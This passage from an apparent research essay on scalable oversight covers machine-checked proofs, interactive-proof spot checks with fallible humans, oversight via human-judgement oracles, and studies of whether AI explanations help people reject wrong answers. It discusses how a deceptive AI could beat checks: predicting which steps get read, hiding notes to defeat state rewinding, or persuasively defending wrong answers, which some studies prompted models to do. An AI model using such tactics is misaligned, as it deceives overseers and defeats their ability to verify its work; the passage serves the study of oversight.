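Burge's default trust lasts only while there is no reason for doubt, which makes it too weak for an overseer. An overseer knows that models trained by reward exploit loopholes and that Lean's kernel has had bugs, so they need positive evidence that the checker works. They can get it by comparing independent checkers and testing them on cases with known answers, much as they would test a thermometer.

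Trust in a colleague is harder to test. The computer scientist Richard Lipton wrote in *the four color theorem* (2009) that he tended to believe Appel and Haken's proof, though not from first-hand knowledge. He knew Appel's son, who had helped with the programming, and admired Haken's modesty about the achievement. These are weak reasons to believe 1,834 calculations. Georges Gonthier had already provided better ones in 2005, when he completed a proof of the theorem in the proof assistant Coq.

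### Proof as a social process

*Social processes and proofs of theorems and programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argues that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because many people read, doubt, simplify, teach and use it. It also argues that formal verifications of computer programs never go through this process, because they are too long and mechanical for anyone to read.

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply the theory to OpenAI's release of 722 papers. They organize their case under the headings of specification, regress and utility.

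Specification concerns who checks the definitions. DeMillo and Lipton's example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, in which the number of corners, minus edges, plus faces, is 2. Euler took for granted that the solid has no holes or cavities. A solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians took about a century to settle on a definition that excludes both. DeMillo and Lipton expect AI to make similar mistakes when it writes formal definitions.

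This is a serious problem, but Lean's users already accept it, and Buzzard's first question is whether the formal statement is the right one. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that software cannot remove the problem, because a formal proof that a definition is correct would have its own statement to interpret. At some point a person has to judge, unaided, whether a formal object means what it should. That is a reason to read the statement carefully but not to read the proof, since Euler's contemporaries read an intelligible proof and still lacked the right definition.

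DeMillo and Lipton even predict that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems. The Lean proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis show that this is false.

In their regress argument, DeMillo and Lipton ask who checks the checker. They argue that a mathematician who accepts a Lean proof must trust the language model that produced it, the translation into Lean, the compiler, the kernel and the operating system. The mathematician doesn't need to trust the model, because the kernel checks the finished proof wherever it came from, but does need to trust the software, as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed. DeMillo and Lipton wrongly blame that episode on blind spots that the two kernels shared.

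Human checking faces a regress too, since somebody would have to check the referee. A more useful question is how likely all the checks are to fail on the same proof, and adding independent kernels makes that less likely. But DeMillo and Lipton identify a danger that is worse for machine-checked mathematics. A single undetected contradiction in a shared library could undermine every proof that depends on it.

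On utility, they suppose that the statement and the software are both perfect, and ask what use an unreadable proof would be. They argue that it conveys only one bit of information, verified or not verified, while mathematicians want ideas they can apply elsewhere. This is a strong objection in mathematics. But a railway engineer who must approve or reject a signalling scheme mostly needs that one bit, provided that the theorem accurately describes the actual railway.

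DeMillo and Lipton challenge AI companies to choose one result, submit it to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone who can explain it and answer the audience's questions. A conference could set a similar test by requiring a video of an author explaining the work.

A talk or video is good evidence of whether the speaker understands a proof, but weaker evidence of whether the theorem is true. A fluent speaker can explain a flawed proof, and Alpöge might have struggled in November to explain a correct one.

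### Must a proof be intelligible?

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that mathematicians must be able to understand a proof and share its ideas. Such a proof gives a reader reasons that do not depend on anyone's word, because in principle the reader can check it alone. De Toffoli and Duede concede that in practice mathematicians often trust one another, and that published proofs contain gaps and small mistakes.

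Much of their argument depends on the phrase "in principle". Fukui points out that the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and that no referee ever read all of it. People who use that theorem rely heavily on other people's word, while someone who runs a proof through several kernels relies on software but can repeat the test without trusting the author. Duede had earlier argued, together with Davey, that a checker's output can give knowledge of a theorem. The two positions are compatible if an intelligible proof provides something beyond that knowledge.

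Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician writing for Proofs and Prompts, believes claims that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Following Descartes, he holds that he doesn't know a theorem is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists every claim until compelled to accept it. Friedman sees Lean as a mechanical version of this sceptic, but finds its certificate an unsatisfying substitute for a person's own scepticism.

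Accepting the certificate is an appeal to authority in that the person hasn't followed the argument. But some authorities deserve belief, and the checker applies the same rules to every author's proof, and anyone can repeat the check. Friedman's standard would also exclude much of what mathematicians say they know, since they use theorems whose proofs they haven't studied. People can also convince themselves that a false proof is correct.

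### How human checking fails

Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, did this himself. He wrote a sixty-page paper arguing that no three-by-three magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. A reviewer thought the paper very probably contained an error but did not look for it, and advised him to formalise the argument in Lean with the help of AI. Lean accepted many of the steps but rejected one.

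At that step, Fukui needed certain expressions never to take square values. His manuscript showed only that they were not squares as polynomials, which is a weaker claim. For example, the polynomial *t*² + 1 is not the square of another polynomial, but it equals 1, a square number, when *t* is 0. Formalisation required Fukui to state the missing claim as a separate assumption, and he then saw that his sixty pages did not prove it.

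Professional mathematicians make such mistakes too. Years after publishing one of his important papers, Vladimir Voevodsky found that a key lemma in it was wrong. He thought such errors survived because people rarely check a trusted author's difficult technical arguments in detail. After years of work, the referees of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture reportedly said they were 99% certain of it, but they could not check all the computations. Hales's project to formalise the proof completed the verification in 2014.

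These cases don't tell us how often referees make mistakes, and Fukui also describes a success. In 1993, Nick Katz's questions during refereeing exposed a gap in Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Wiles and Richard Taylor then repaired. In general, we can expect a kernel to do better because it applies the same rules to every step, however long the proof and whoever wrote it. Human readers get tired, skip what looks routine and are less strict with authors who have a good reputation. A sound kernel provides stronger evidence than a human reader can on the narrow question of whether the steps prove the formal statement.

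Formal checking does not rule out understanding. Lawrence Paulson notes in *When is a computer proof a proof?* (2023) that some formal languages are designed for people to read. Five days after Alpöge's release, a rewritten proof appeared in a compact edition about 150 times shorter than the original. Mathematicians have also begun writing guides to the argument, although an early 265-page guide relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove. They can do this work knowing that the theorem is true, and can use the kernel to check each simplification.

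### Knowing that a claim is true and seeing why

Much of the dispute comes from conflating being justified in believing a claim with understanding why it is true. For example, *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* (2026) observes that everyone is satisfied the four-colour theorem is true, yet nobody has a proof that lets a reader see why four colours are enough. The mathematician William Thurston thought Appel and Haken's proof of the theorem was controversial mainly because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true, and that doubts about its correctness played little part.

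Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that a proof needs more than correctness to be valuable to mathematicians. They use "value" to mean everything that proofs contribute to mathematics, and they deliberately avoid centring their argument on justification. Their conclusion could therefore be true even if a machine-checked proof is an excellent reason to believe a theorem.

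Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that correctly rules on the truth of any mathematical statement. He thought it would end mathematics, because mathematicians develop new methods and concepts while searching for proofs. An overseer, though, would be delighted to have the oracle, because it would settle any question they could state mathematically. They would only need to choose the right question.

An overseer therefore needs justification to accept or reject a claim with a fixed formal statement, but doesn't need to understand the proof. They do need to understand the statement and its assumptions. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) describes this division of labour as letting the verifier check the answer and the human check the question.

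Understanding the proof becomes more important when circumstances change. Suppose the trains in the engineer's scheme can never meet because each section of track has one electronic token, and a train may enter only while holding it. An engineer who knows this can see at once that a new siding is safe if it has its own token, and that a fault that duplicates tokens is dangerous. An engineer who has only the certificate must ask for a new proof after each change. That may be acceptable during planning, when AI can produce proofs easily, but not during an emergency at night. Understanding also helps if an assumption is slightly wrong. If trains need 950 metres to stop instead of 900, the engineer will want to know whether the argument left enough margin.

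A proof checker's kernel can't justify belief in a claim that has no adequate formal statement. Whether the new signalling is worth its price, for example, depends on forecasts and priorities, so the overseer has to weigh the AI's reasons or rely on someone else who has. Understanding the reasons is part of being justified in believing such a claim, but a feeling of understanding is not enough. The students Zhu and colleagues tested judged no better with written justifications than without them.

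## Can a person verify a long argument by checking only parts of it?

Reading a random sample of an argument is a poor way to find one mistake. Suppose the railway engineer's sixty-page derivation has 1,200 steps and one of them is wrong. If the engineer checks 60 steps at random, the chance of finding the mistake is 5%, and it is lower if the AI can predict which steps the engineer will read.

An interactive proof with one prover improves on this in two ways. The verifier picks each check at random after the prover has fixed its claim, so the prover cannot prepare for it. The checks also have a special form, in which a single mistake anywhere shows up in a large share of them. Each passed check is then real evidence, and a few of them can be enough. (Debate belongs to the same theory but adds a second prover.)

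### A test for matrix multiplication

Zhang and colleagues use an example that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. A matrix here is a square table of numbers. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices by the schoolbook method takes about *n*³ multiplications. Suppose an AI claims that the product of *A* and *B* is *C*. The verifier tosses a coin for each column to make a list *t* of zeros and ones. It multiplies *B* by *t*, multiplies the result by *A*, and compares this with *C* times *t*. If the AI is right, the two results always match. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes *n*² multiplications, and the test does this three times, so for *n* = 1,000 it takes about three million multiplications instead of a billion.

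Here is a small case in which the AI has got the bottom right entry wrong:

```
A = 1 2     B = 2 0     true product =  4  4     claimed C =  4  4
    3 4         1 2                    10  8                 10  9
```

There are four possible lists, and two of them expose the error.

| *t* | *A*(*Bt*) | *Ct* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Pass |
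| (0, 1) | (4, 8) | (4, 9) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (8, 18) | (8, 19) | Fail |

At least half the lists expose an error in any wrong product, whatever its size. Let *D* be the true product minus *C*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has a nonzero entry, say in row *j* and column *k*. The test passes only if every entry of *Dt* is zero. If all the coin tosses except the one for column *k* are held fixed, switching that toss from 0 to 1 changes entry *j* of *Dt* by a nonzero amount, so at least one of the two outcomes leaves that entry nonzero and exposes the error.

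A false claim therefore passes one test at most half the time, five independent tests about 3% of the time, and twenty tests less than once in a million. These limits hold only if *t* is hidden from the AI until it has given its answer. If the AI had access to the list (1, 0) beforehand, it could put any error in the second column and still pass.

Noga Amit and colleagues use interactive proofs in what they call self-proving models. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes these as models that give an answer and then prove it to a verifier. Soundness holds as usual, but completeness holds only on average over the questions, so the verifier may reject some right answers that the model fails to prove. The method also covers only problems that already have an interactive proof.

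### When the person checking makes mistakes

Zhang and colleagues describe each check with three numbers to allow for mistakes by both the person and an honest AI. A correctly performed check passes a false claim with probability at most *q*. The person performs the check correctly with probability at least *c*. If the claim is true, an honest AI supplies what the check needs with probability at least *a*.

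In the worst case, a false claim passes whenever the person makes a mistake in the check. It is then rejected only if the person performs the check correctly and the check exposes the error in the argument, so it passes with probability at most *q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The person keeps a score, which starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/*q̄*, and if any check fails, the person rejects the claim. The person accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest false acceptance rate they will tolerate, and rejects it if they run out of time first. For δ = 5%, the score has to reach 20. If each check passes a false claim half the time and the person makes no mistakes, the score doubles with each pass. It is 16 after four passes and 32 after five, so the person accepts after the fifth.

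Zhang and colleagues prove two theorems about this procedure. The soundness theorem is that the probability of a false claim ever reaching the threshold is at most δ, whatever the AI does. If the claim is false, each check multiplies the score by 1/*q̄* with probability at most *q̄* and otherwise reduces it to zero, so the score never grows on average. A score that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The completeness theorem is that the probability of the person accepting a true claim is at least the product of *a* × *c* over all the rounds, if there is time for enough checks.

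Together, these two results mean that each extra check makes a person less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one. The table shows how many checks a person needs to limit the chance of accepting a false claim to 5% if they make a mistake on 1% of checks.

| Chance that a correct check exposes a false claim | Checks needed | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 95% |
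| 1 in 20 | 60 | 55% |
| 1 in 100 | 302 | 5% |

The figures are based on the assumptions that an honest AI always answers adequately, that the person slips equally often on every check, and that every slip produces the wrong result. In the second row, the person would need 59 checks instead of 60 if they never slipped, but their slips make them reject nearly half of all true claims. To accept 90% of true claims with checks this weak, they could slip only about once in 560 checks.

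A scheduling example in the same work shows how easily checks can be too weak. An organiser reviews a conference timetable against a list of 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. If the timetable breaks only one requirement, a requirement picked at random has a 1 in 100 chance of being the broken one. If the organiser makes a mistake on one check in ten, the timetable would have to pass 332 random checks before being accepted, so it would be quicker to go through the whole list once.

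An overseer will also want to check whatever looks suspicious. Zhang and colleagues allow this, but only the random checks provide guaranteed evidence. If the organiser picks a requirement at random in a fifth of the rounds and follows hunches in the rest, the number of passes needed rises from 332 to 1,663.

The value of *c* is the hardest to justify because it must hold after any conversation with any AI, including one that gives accurate answers in a form that makes the check harder. A success rate averaged over many people does not establish this.

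### Several small checks or one large one

Someone with limited effort could put it all into one thorough check or divide it among several small ones. Dividing it gives each check less attention, and a true claim then has to pass all of them. This is worthwhile only if the small checks are easy enough to make up for both disadvantages.

Zhang and colleagues turn this into a condition. If γ is the highest false rejection rate the person will tolerate, *n* small checks are enough if the person performs each one correctly with a probability of at least the larger of these two numbers:

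- (1 − δ^(1/*n*)) / (1 − *q*), which keeps false claims out
- (1 − γ)^(1/*n*) / *a*, which lets true claims through

They apply it to two 20-by-20 matrices, with limits of 5% on false acceptance and 10% on false rejection. For five of Freivalds' tests, with *a* = 99%, the two numbers are about 90% and 99%, so the person needs to get each test right 99% of the time. A single direct multiplication would need only 95% reliability, because it exposes every error if done correctly. But it is a much bigger task, and the person in the example does it with only 93.8% reliability, so false acceptance could be as high as 6.2%, above the 5% limit. With the five small tests, false acceptance is at most 3.3%, and the person accepts at least 91% of true claims. With four tests the person would accept too many false claims, and with six they would reject too many true ones.

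The researchers assumed these reliabilities instead of measuring them. They modelled reliability as rising with effort and expertise and falling with the amount of material a person has to keep in mind. When they halved the assumed mental load of direct multiplication, it also met both targets. The example shows that small checks can do better, but we would need to measure real people's performance to know how often they do.

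### Checking the steps of an ordinary argument

Freivalds' test comes with a proof that every false claim fails at least half the possible checks, but an argument in ordinary prose has no such proof. The best we can do is split the argument into steps and hope that any error will be visible in one of them.

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested this with people, using a method called factored evaluation. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a true or false claim about it, and backed the claim with an argument. In the longer arguments, quotations supported several smaller claims, which supported the main one. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. The judges had not read the review, and each was meant to judge a single step without seeing the others. The main claim passed only if every step looked likely to be valid.

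The analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgements. Without an argument, the judges' median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims. With the longer arguments and the best settings, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. But the result depended heavily on the settings, which the researchers chose after seeing the data. Those settings in effect gave the most sceptical judge of each step a veto. Under a more ordinary rule, which required the lower-middle judgement of each step to be at least 50%, the method accepted half the true claims and about a third of the false ones.

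Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read. For most steps the average estimate was above 50%, even when the expert had written the claim to be false. Some errors were nearly impossible to detect by reading one step alone. One false claim was that a film's activists were high-school students. The supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer meant as insults to immature adults. The evidence that they were adults was scattered across the review, so no short quotation could convey it.

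This breaks the condition the theorems depend on. If every step of a false argument looks fine to someone who sees only that step, a check may have almost no chance of exposing the error, and adding more checks then barely helps. Many of the true claims failed instead because the experts had made mistakes in building the arguments.

Ought's experiment came before Zhang and colleagues' theory and did not use their random checks. Zhang and colleagues have tested their approach only with language models as verifiers, and they write that nobody has tested whether people can perform the checks reliably. In their simulations, one model answered a multiple-choice question and a second model challenged the answer. On difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of another model's correct first answers unchanged and 15% of its wrong ones. On a harder set of questions, it accepted 25%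 of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its acceptance was no longer evidence that an answer was correct.

They also told the answering model to defend wrong answers on purpose. Haiku accepted 6% of these, or 9% when the model was told that it faced a smaller verifier and should keep up a convincing defence. These rates are low but cover only two ways of cheating by one model. The simulations do not test the theorems, because the verifiers made up their own challenges and used neither random checks nor the score.

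### When the claim depends on human judgement

Some claims depend on many small judgements, such as whether drivers would find each signal on a railway line confusing. Computer scientists model such a claim as a calculation that combines a person's answers to short questions. In this model, as in the theory of debate, the person is a *human-judgement oracle*, a black box whose answers define what is correct. An AI claims to know the result of the calculation, and the verifier wants to confirm it by asking the person far fewer questions than the full calculation requires.

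*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no method with one prover can do this for every such calculation. For some calculations, the number of questions the verifier has to ask grows in proportion to the calculation's length. This is true even if the verifier talks to the prover for longer or assumes that the prover has limited computing power.

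Suppose the conclusion depends on whether the number of "yes" answers among 1,000 is odd or even, so that changing one answer reverses it. A verifier who checks 100 answers at random has a 90% chance of missing the one the AI lied about. If the answers are unrelated, the other 999 can't reveal the lie.

The theorem is about an oracle whose answers are independent random draws (the "ROM" in the title stands for random oracle model). A person's answers are not independent, since someone who finds one signal confusing will probably find a similar one confusing too. The theorem therefore rules out a method that works for every oracle, but it does not rule out methods that use some regularity in the answers or in the calculation. Chen and colleagues found methods that use each kind of regularity.

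Their first result is for *robust* calculations, whose conclusion stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the answers are wrong. In the simplest version, the AI lists every question with its answer and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which prevents the AI from changing the list later. The AI then uses established cryptography to prove that these answers lead to its conclusion. The verifier picks entries at random and asks the person those questions to check the AI's answers. If the conclusion is false, more than a fraction ε of the entries must be wrong, so each random question has at least an ε chance of revealing a wrong answer.

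If an AI's calculation uses 10,000 judgements and can tolerate 5% of them being wrong, its conclusion can be false only if more than 5% are wrong. In that case, a person who checks 40 judgements at random will miss every wrong one at most 13% of the time. Checking 60 lowers that chance to less than 5%.

The proof assumes that the person always answers the same question in the same way. Ought's judges disagreed with one another a great deal, and one person may not be consistent either. If someone contradicted their usual answer on just 1% of questions, a verifier who asked 60 questions would reject 45% of correct lists, as in the second row of the earlier table. The verifier could allow a few mismatches but would then have to ask more questions.

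Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural assumption because people make mistakes, and a conclusion that changes with a few answers doesn't mean much. They suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. The robustness assumption suits claims about averages, such as whether drivers generally find the new signals clear, but it suits many safety claims badly. "None of these 10,000 situations is dangerous" is false if even one is dangerous. Asking several people about each situation makes every verdict more reliable, but wrong answers that make up a tiny fraction of the total can still change one verdict and reverse the conclusion.

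The second result drops robustness and assumes instead that the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. If the AI lies about even one answer, its version of the answers must therefore differ from the true one almost everywhere, so one random question will almost always expose the lie. A database can be put into this form, but it is harder to see how a person's answers could be, because the random question will usually fall between the meaningful ones and won't correspond to anything a person could be asked.

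A later paper, *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), makes these checks more efficient when the verifier controls the computer on which the AI runs. The verifier saves the AI's state, asks one question, restores the saved state and asks the next. The AI answers each question without knowing the others, so it cannot adjust its answers to fit them, and the method needs no cryptography. It fails if the AI can keep notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore.

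Guan and colleagues tested the method with an image classifier as the oracle. The calculation queried the classifier on up to 67 million partial views of a handwritten digit and took the majority verdict. The verifier, a computer program, typically needed about 76 questions to bring the chance of accepting a false result below one in a trillion. Few questions were enough because the majority verdicts in this task could stay the same despite a large share of wrong answers.

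Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, avoid the impossibility result without assuming robustness. The person or laboratory that answers a question adds a digital signature that nobody else can forge. The AI can then prove that its conclusion follows from signed answers, so the verifier doesn't need to ask again. This would work for the claim about 10,000 dangerous situations, but someone would have to judge all 10,000 once, because the AI can't use its own predictions of what the person would say. The verifier also has to trust whoever holds the signing key.

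All these methods also require a written procedure for turning the small answers into a conclusion. For the timetable, the procedure is the list of requirements. An overseer often has no such procedure for deciding whether an AI's medical diagnosis or research plan is right. Chen and colleagues leave open whether anyone can build a protocol for tasks the verifier doesn't know how to do.

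## Do explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

When a claim has no formal statement and no test with a known error rate, the overseer usually has to judge it from the AI's own explanation. Language models usually add reasons, worked steps or supporting facts to their answers, and an overseer might reasonably hope that these will help a reader notice when an answer is wrong.

Explanations may help because they give the overseer something to test. Suppose an AI tells the railway engineer that a new timetable is safe. The engineer can't tell from that alone where to start checking. If the AI adds that the timetable leaves at least four minutes between trains at every junction, the engineer can check the timings there. An explanation of a wrong answer must contain a false statement, a bad step or a gap, so a careful reader has some chance of finding the flaw.

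Explanations may not help, because people may take an explanation as a sign that the answer is right without checking the explanation. A language model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. If explanations make people accept more answers of both kinds, people will feel better informed but be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Much of the research concerns *overreliance*, or accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, or leaving a decision to the AI when a person should make it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that the word describes what people do, not how much they trust the AI. They mention lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented, which was overreliance however much the lawyers trusted the model in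 general.

### Agreement with right and wrong answers

Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether or not it was right. Chenglei Si and colleagues found the same in 2024 with explanations written by a language model, in a fact-checking study with 16 people per group. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people two-option questions that people in a pilot had got right less than half the time. A made-up AI called Theta answered each question, sometimes wrongly, and the researchers varied what came with the answer.

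| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

When people saw only Theta's answer, they agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, probably because the researchers had deliberately picked difficult questions. Adding an explanation raised agreement by 11 points when Theta was right and by 5 points when it was wrong. Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong, 65% of those who saw only the answer said they would ask one, compared with 28% of those who also saw an explanation. Links to sources worked better, raising agreement with right answers and lowering agreement with wrong ones.

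*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on wrong answers. The researchers asked 162 people to check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three science articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a search algorithm ranked as most relevant, and another saw an explanation by a language model that the researchers had told to justify the answer.

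The three groups had similar overall accuracy but made different mistakes. Irons and colleagues report each group's accuracy and acceptance rate, which together give its error rates. Because 30% of the answers were wrong, accuracy minus acceptance rate equals 0.3 × (1 − 2*f*), where *f* is the share of wrong answers the group accepted.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
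| Seconds per correct judgement | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Accuracy | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| False acceptance rate (approximate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| False rejection rate (approximate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

People who read explanations were the fastest and just as confident as the others, but they missed about three in five errors. The difference in accuracy came mainly from answers that listed or summarised several points. The groups were about equally accurate on short facts such as a location.

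The comparison was somewhat hard on explanations. People who saw them could not open the article, and the instructions told them that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. They therefore had some reason to treat the explanation as a second opinion, when in fact the model had orders to defend the answer. (It sometimes pointed out the error anyway, and the researchers left those explanations in.)

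### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. In its main example, an AI says that there is a way through a maze. A person who sees only this answer has to trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can follow it and check that it never crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding a path.

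Even here, the check can show that the AI's answer is right but not that it is wrong. If the drawn path crosses a wall, the explanation has failed, but another path might still exist. If the question were which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld expect that a path to one exit would hardly help, because the person would still have to find the paths to the other two. They expect it would help if the AI drew the shortest path to each exit.

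Many explanations in earlier research did not give people enough information to check the answer. For example, software that classifies film reviews might call a review positive and highlight the words that most influenced that classification, such as praise for the special effects. The highlighting may accurately show what influenced the software, but the reviewer may have gone on to say that the film was terrible, and the reader can only find out by reading the rest. By contrast, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that gives Albert Einstein's birthplace is enough to confirm where he was born.

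Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier experiments by whether the explanations allowed this kind of check. They found five in which a person with AI advice did better than both the person alone and the AI alone, and in which the improvement could be partly credited to the explanation. Those were the only five whose explanations they had classed as allowing the check.

This perfect match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld sorted the studies after the results were known, and deciding whether an explanation allows verification takes judgement. One of the five is Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment, where people may have succeeded partly by deferring to the model when they did not know the answer. The standard is also demanding, since an explanation could help people catch more errors without making them more accurate than the AI.

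Some of Kim and colleagues' results support the thesis more directly. Three of their twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contain contradictions. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes it about half. Across answers with and without links, people agreed with 70% of the wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction, 83% when it was consistent and about 73% when there was none. Most people still agreed with the wrong answer when a reader could find the contradiction with simple arithmetic or by comparing two sentences.

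Fok and Weld also object to the usual definition of overreliance because it depends on how a decision turned out. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time, the person should follow the AI when unsure, and doing so is sensible even if the AI turns out to be wrong. This is a fair point about individual decisions, but someone who always defers to the AI provides no oversight.

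### When readers cannot solve the problem themselves

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who relied on the explanation because they usually could not work out the answer themselves. High-school graduates judged answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. They knew the basics of these subjects but had not studied for an exam this hard. Each judged eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgement.

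The experiment had five conditions, with 25 people in each. Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw the reasoning trace, which is the text a model produces before it answers, or a summary of it, which is closer to what commercial chatbots display. In the other two conditions, another model wrote the explanation afterwards, either arguing that the answer was right or giving arguments for and against it.

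| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| One-sided explanation | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 21 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

These are poor results for oversight. Even when people saw arguments for both sides, they accepted nearly half of the wrong answers, and their overall accuracy never rose above about 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

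Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations and reasoning traces persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation, which argued for and against the answer, helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't quite support this. Every kind of explanation widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones, and the reasoning trace widened it as much as the two-sided explanation did. They also report that 47% of accepted answers were wrong when people saw the answer alone, compared with 44% with the one-sided explanation and 41% with the two-sided one, so on this measure too any explanation was better than none.

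The two-sided explanation had the lowest false acceptance rate, the measure that matters most if accepting a wrong answer would do serious harm. But the samples are small. The percentages correspond to 52 of 96 wrong answers accepted with the answer alone and 45 of 96 with arguments for and against, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Participants also said how familiar each problem was. When they said they did not know how to solve it, they judged 47% of answers correctly with the answer alone, 51% with a one-sided explanation, 57% with arguments for and against, and 59% with the reasoning trace. When they said they knew the solution at once, they did best with little or no explanation (80% with the answer alone) and judged only 62% correctly with arguments for and against. These comparisons rest on even fewer judgements, but a well-written case against a right answer could plausibly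 unsettle someone who had already solved the problem.

The same model writes the arguments on both sides, so it may argue the weaker case badly or miss the actual error. Full debate is meant to solve this problem by giving each side to an AI that tries to win.

### When explanations did help

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that explanations help. The researchers gave 80 university students ten reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI answered six correctly. The students were in four groups of 20, and all of them saw the AI's answers.

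| Shown with the AI's answer | Overall accuracy | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Explanation by a language model | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Explanations by the language model raised people's accuracy by 24 points, to well above the AI's own score of 60%. People did better both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, which would not happen if the explanations merely made them agree with it more. They still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

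The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which a person works out which shape completes a pattern. In a study with 100 participants, people working alone solved 25% of the puzzles, while people who saw an AI's answer solved 54% to 61%. Whether they also saw an explanation made no significant difference. People who read a language model's explanation corrected 16% of the AI's errors, the lowest of any group, though the differences between groups could have been due to chance.

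The contrast may arise because LSAT questions are in words and contain everything needed to answer them, so a reader can compare each sentence of the explanation with the question. In a visual puzzle, the reader has to translate the sentences back into shapes and positions. The exam problems that Palod and colleagues used are also mostly in words, but checking a step may require physics that the reader doesn't know.

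The form of the explanation probably mattered too. Cohen and colleagues asked the model for one or two sentences about every answer option, not only the one it chose, and showed participants the unedited text. When the model chose wrongly, participants could therefore compare what it wrote about the wrong and right options. This is like drawing a path to all three exits of the maze.

Cohen and colleagues point out that they cannot separate these causes because the two tasks also used different models and explanations of different quality. All the participants came from science and engineering programmes and may be better than most people at following a logical argument.

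The LSAT result also complicates Fok and Weld's account. One of the 29 experiments they sorted, by Bansal and colleagues, used written explanations of logical reasoning questions, and they classed those explanations as not allowing verification. Cohen and colleagues reused expert explanations from that study and also found that they helped little. But a language model's explanations of the same questions helped a great deal. So whether people can verify an answer depends on what the explanation contains, not only on the type of task. This makes the account harder to test, because researchers may be inclined to call an explanation checkable once they know it helped.

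### Do better models give better explanations?

We might expect explanations to become more useful as models improve. To find out, we need a measure that separates the contribution of the explanation from how easy the answer was to judge anyway. The balanced score that Zhu and colleagues propose, called *balanced verifiability*, is meant to do this. A reader first judges each answer without a justification, which sorts the answers into four groups:

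- right answers that the reader accepted
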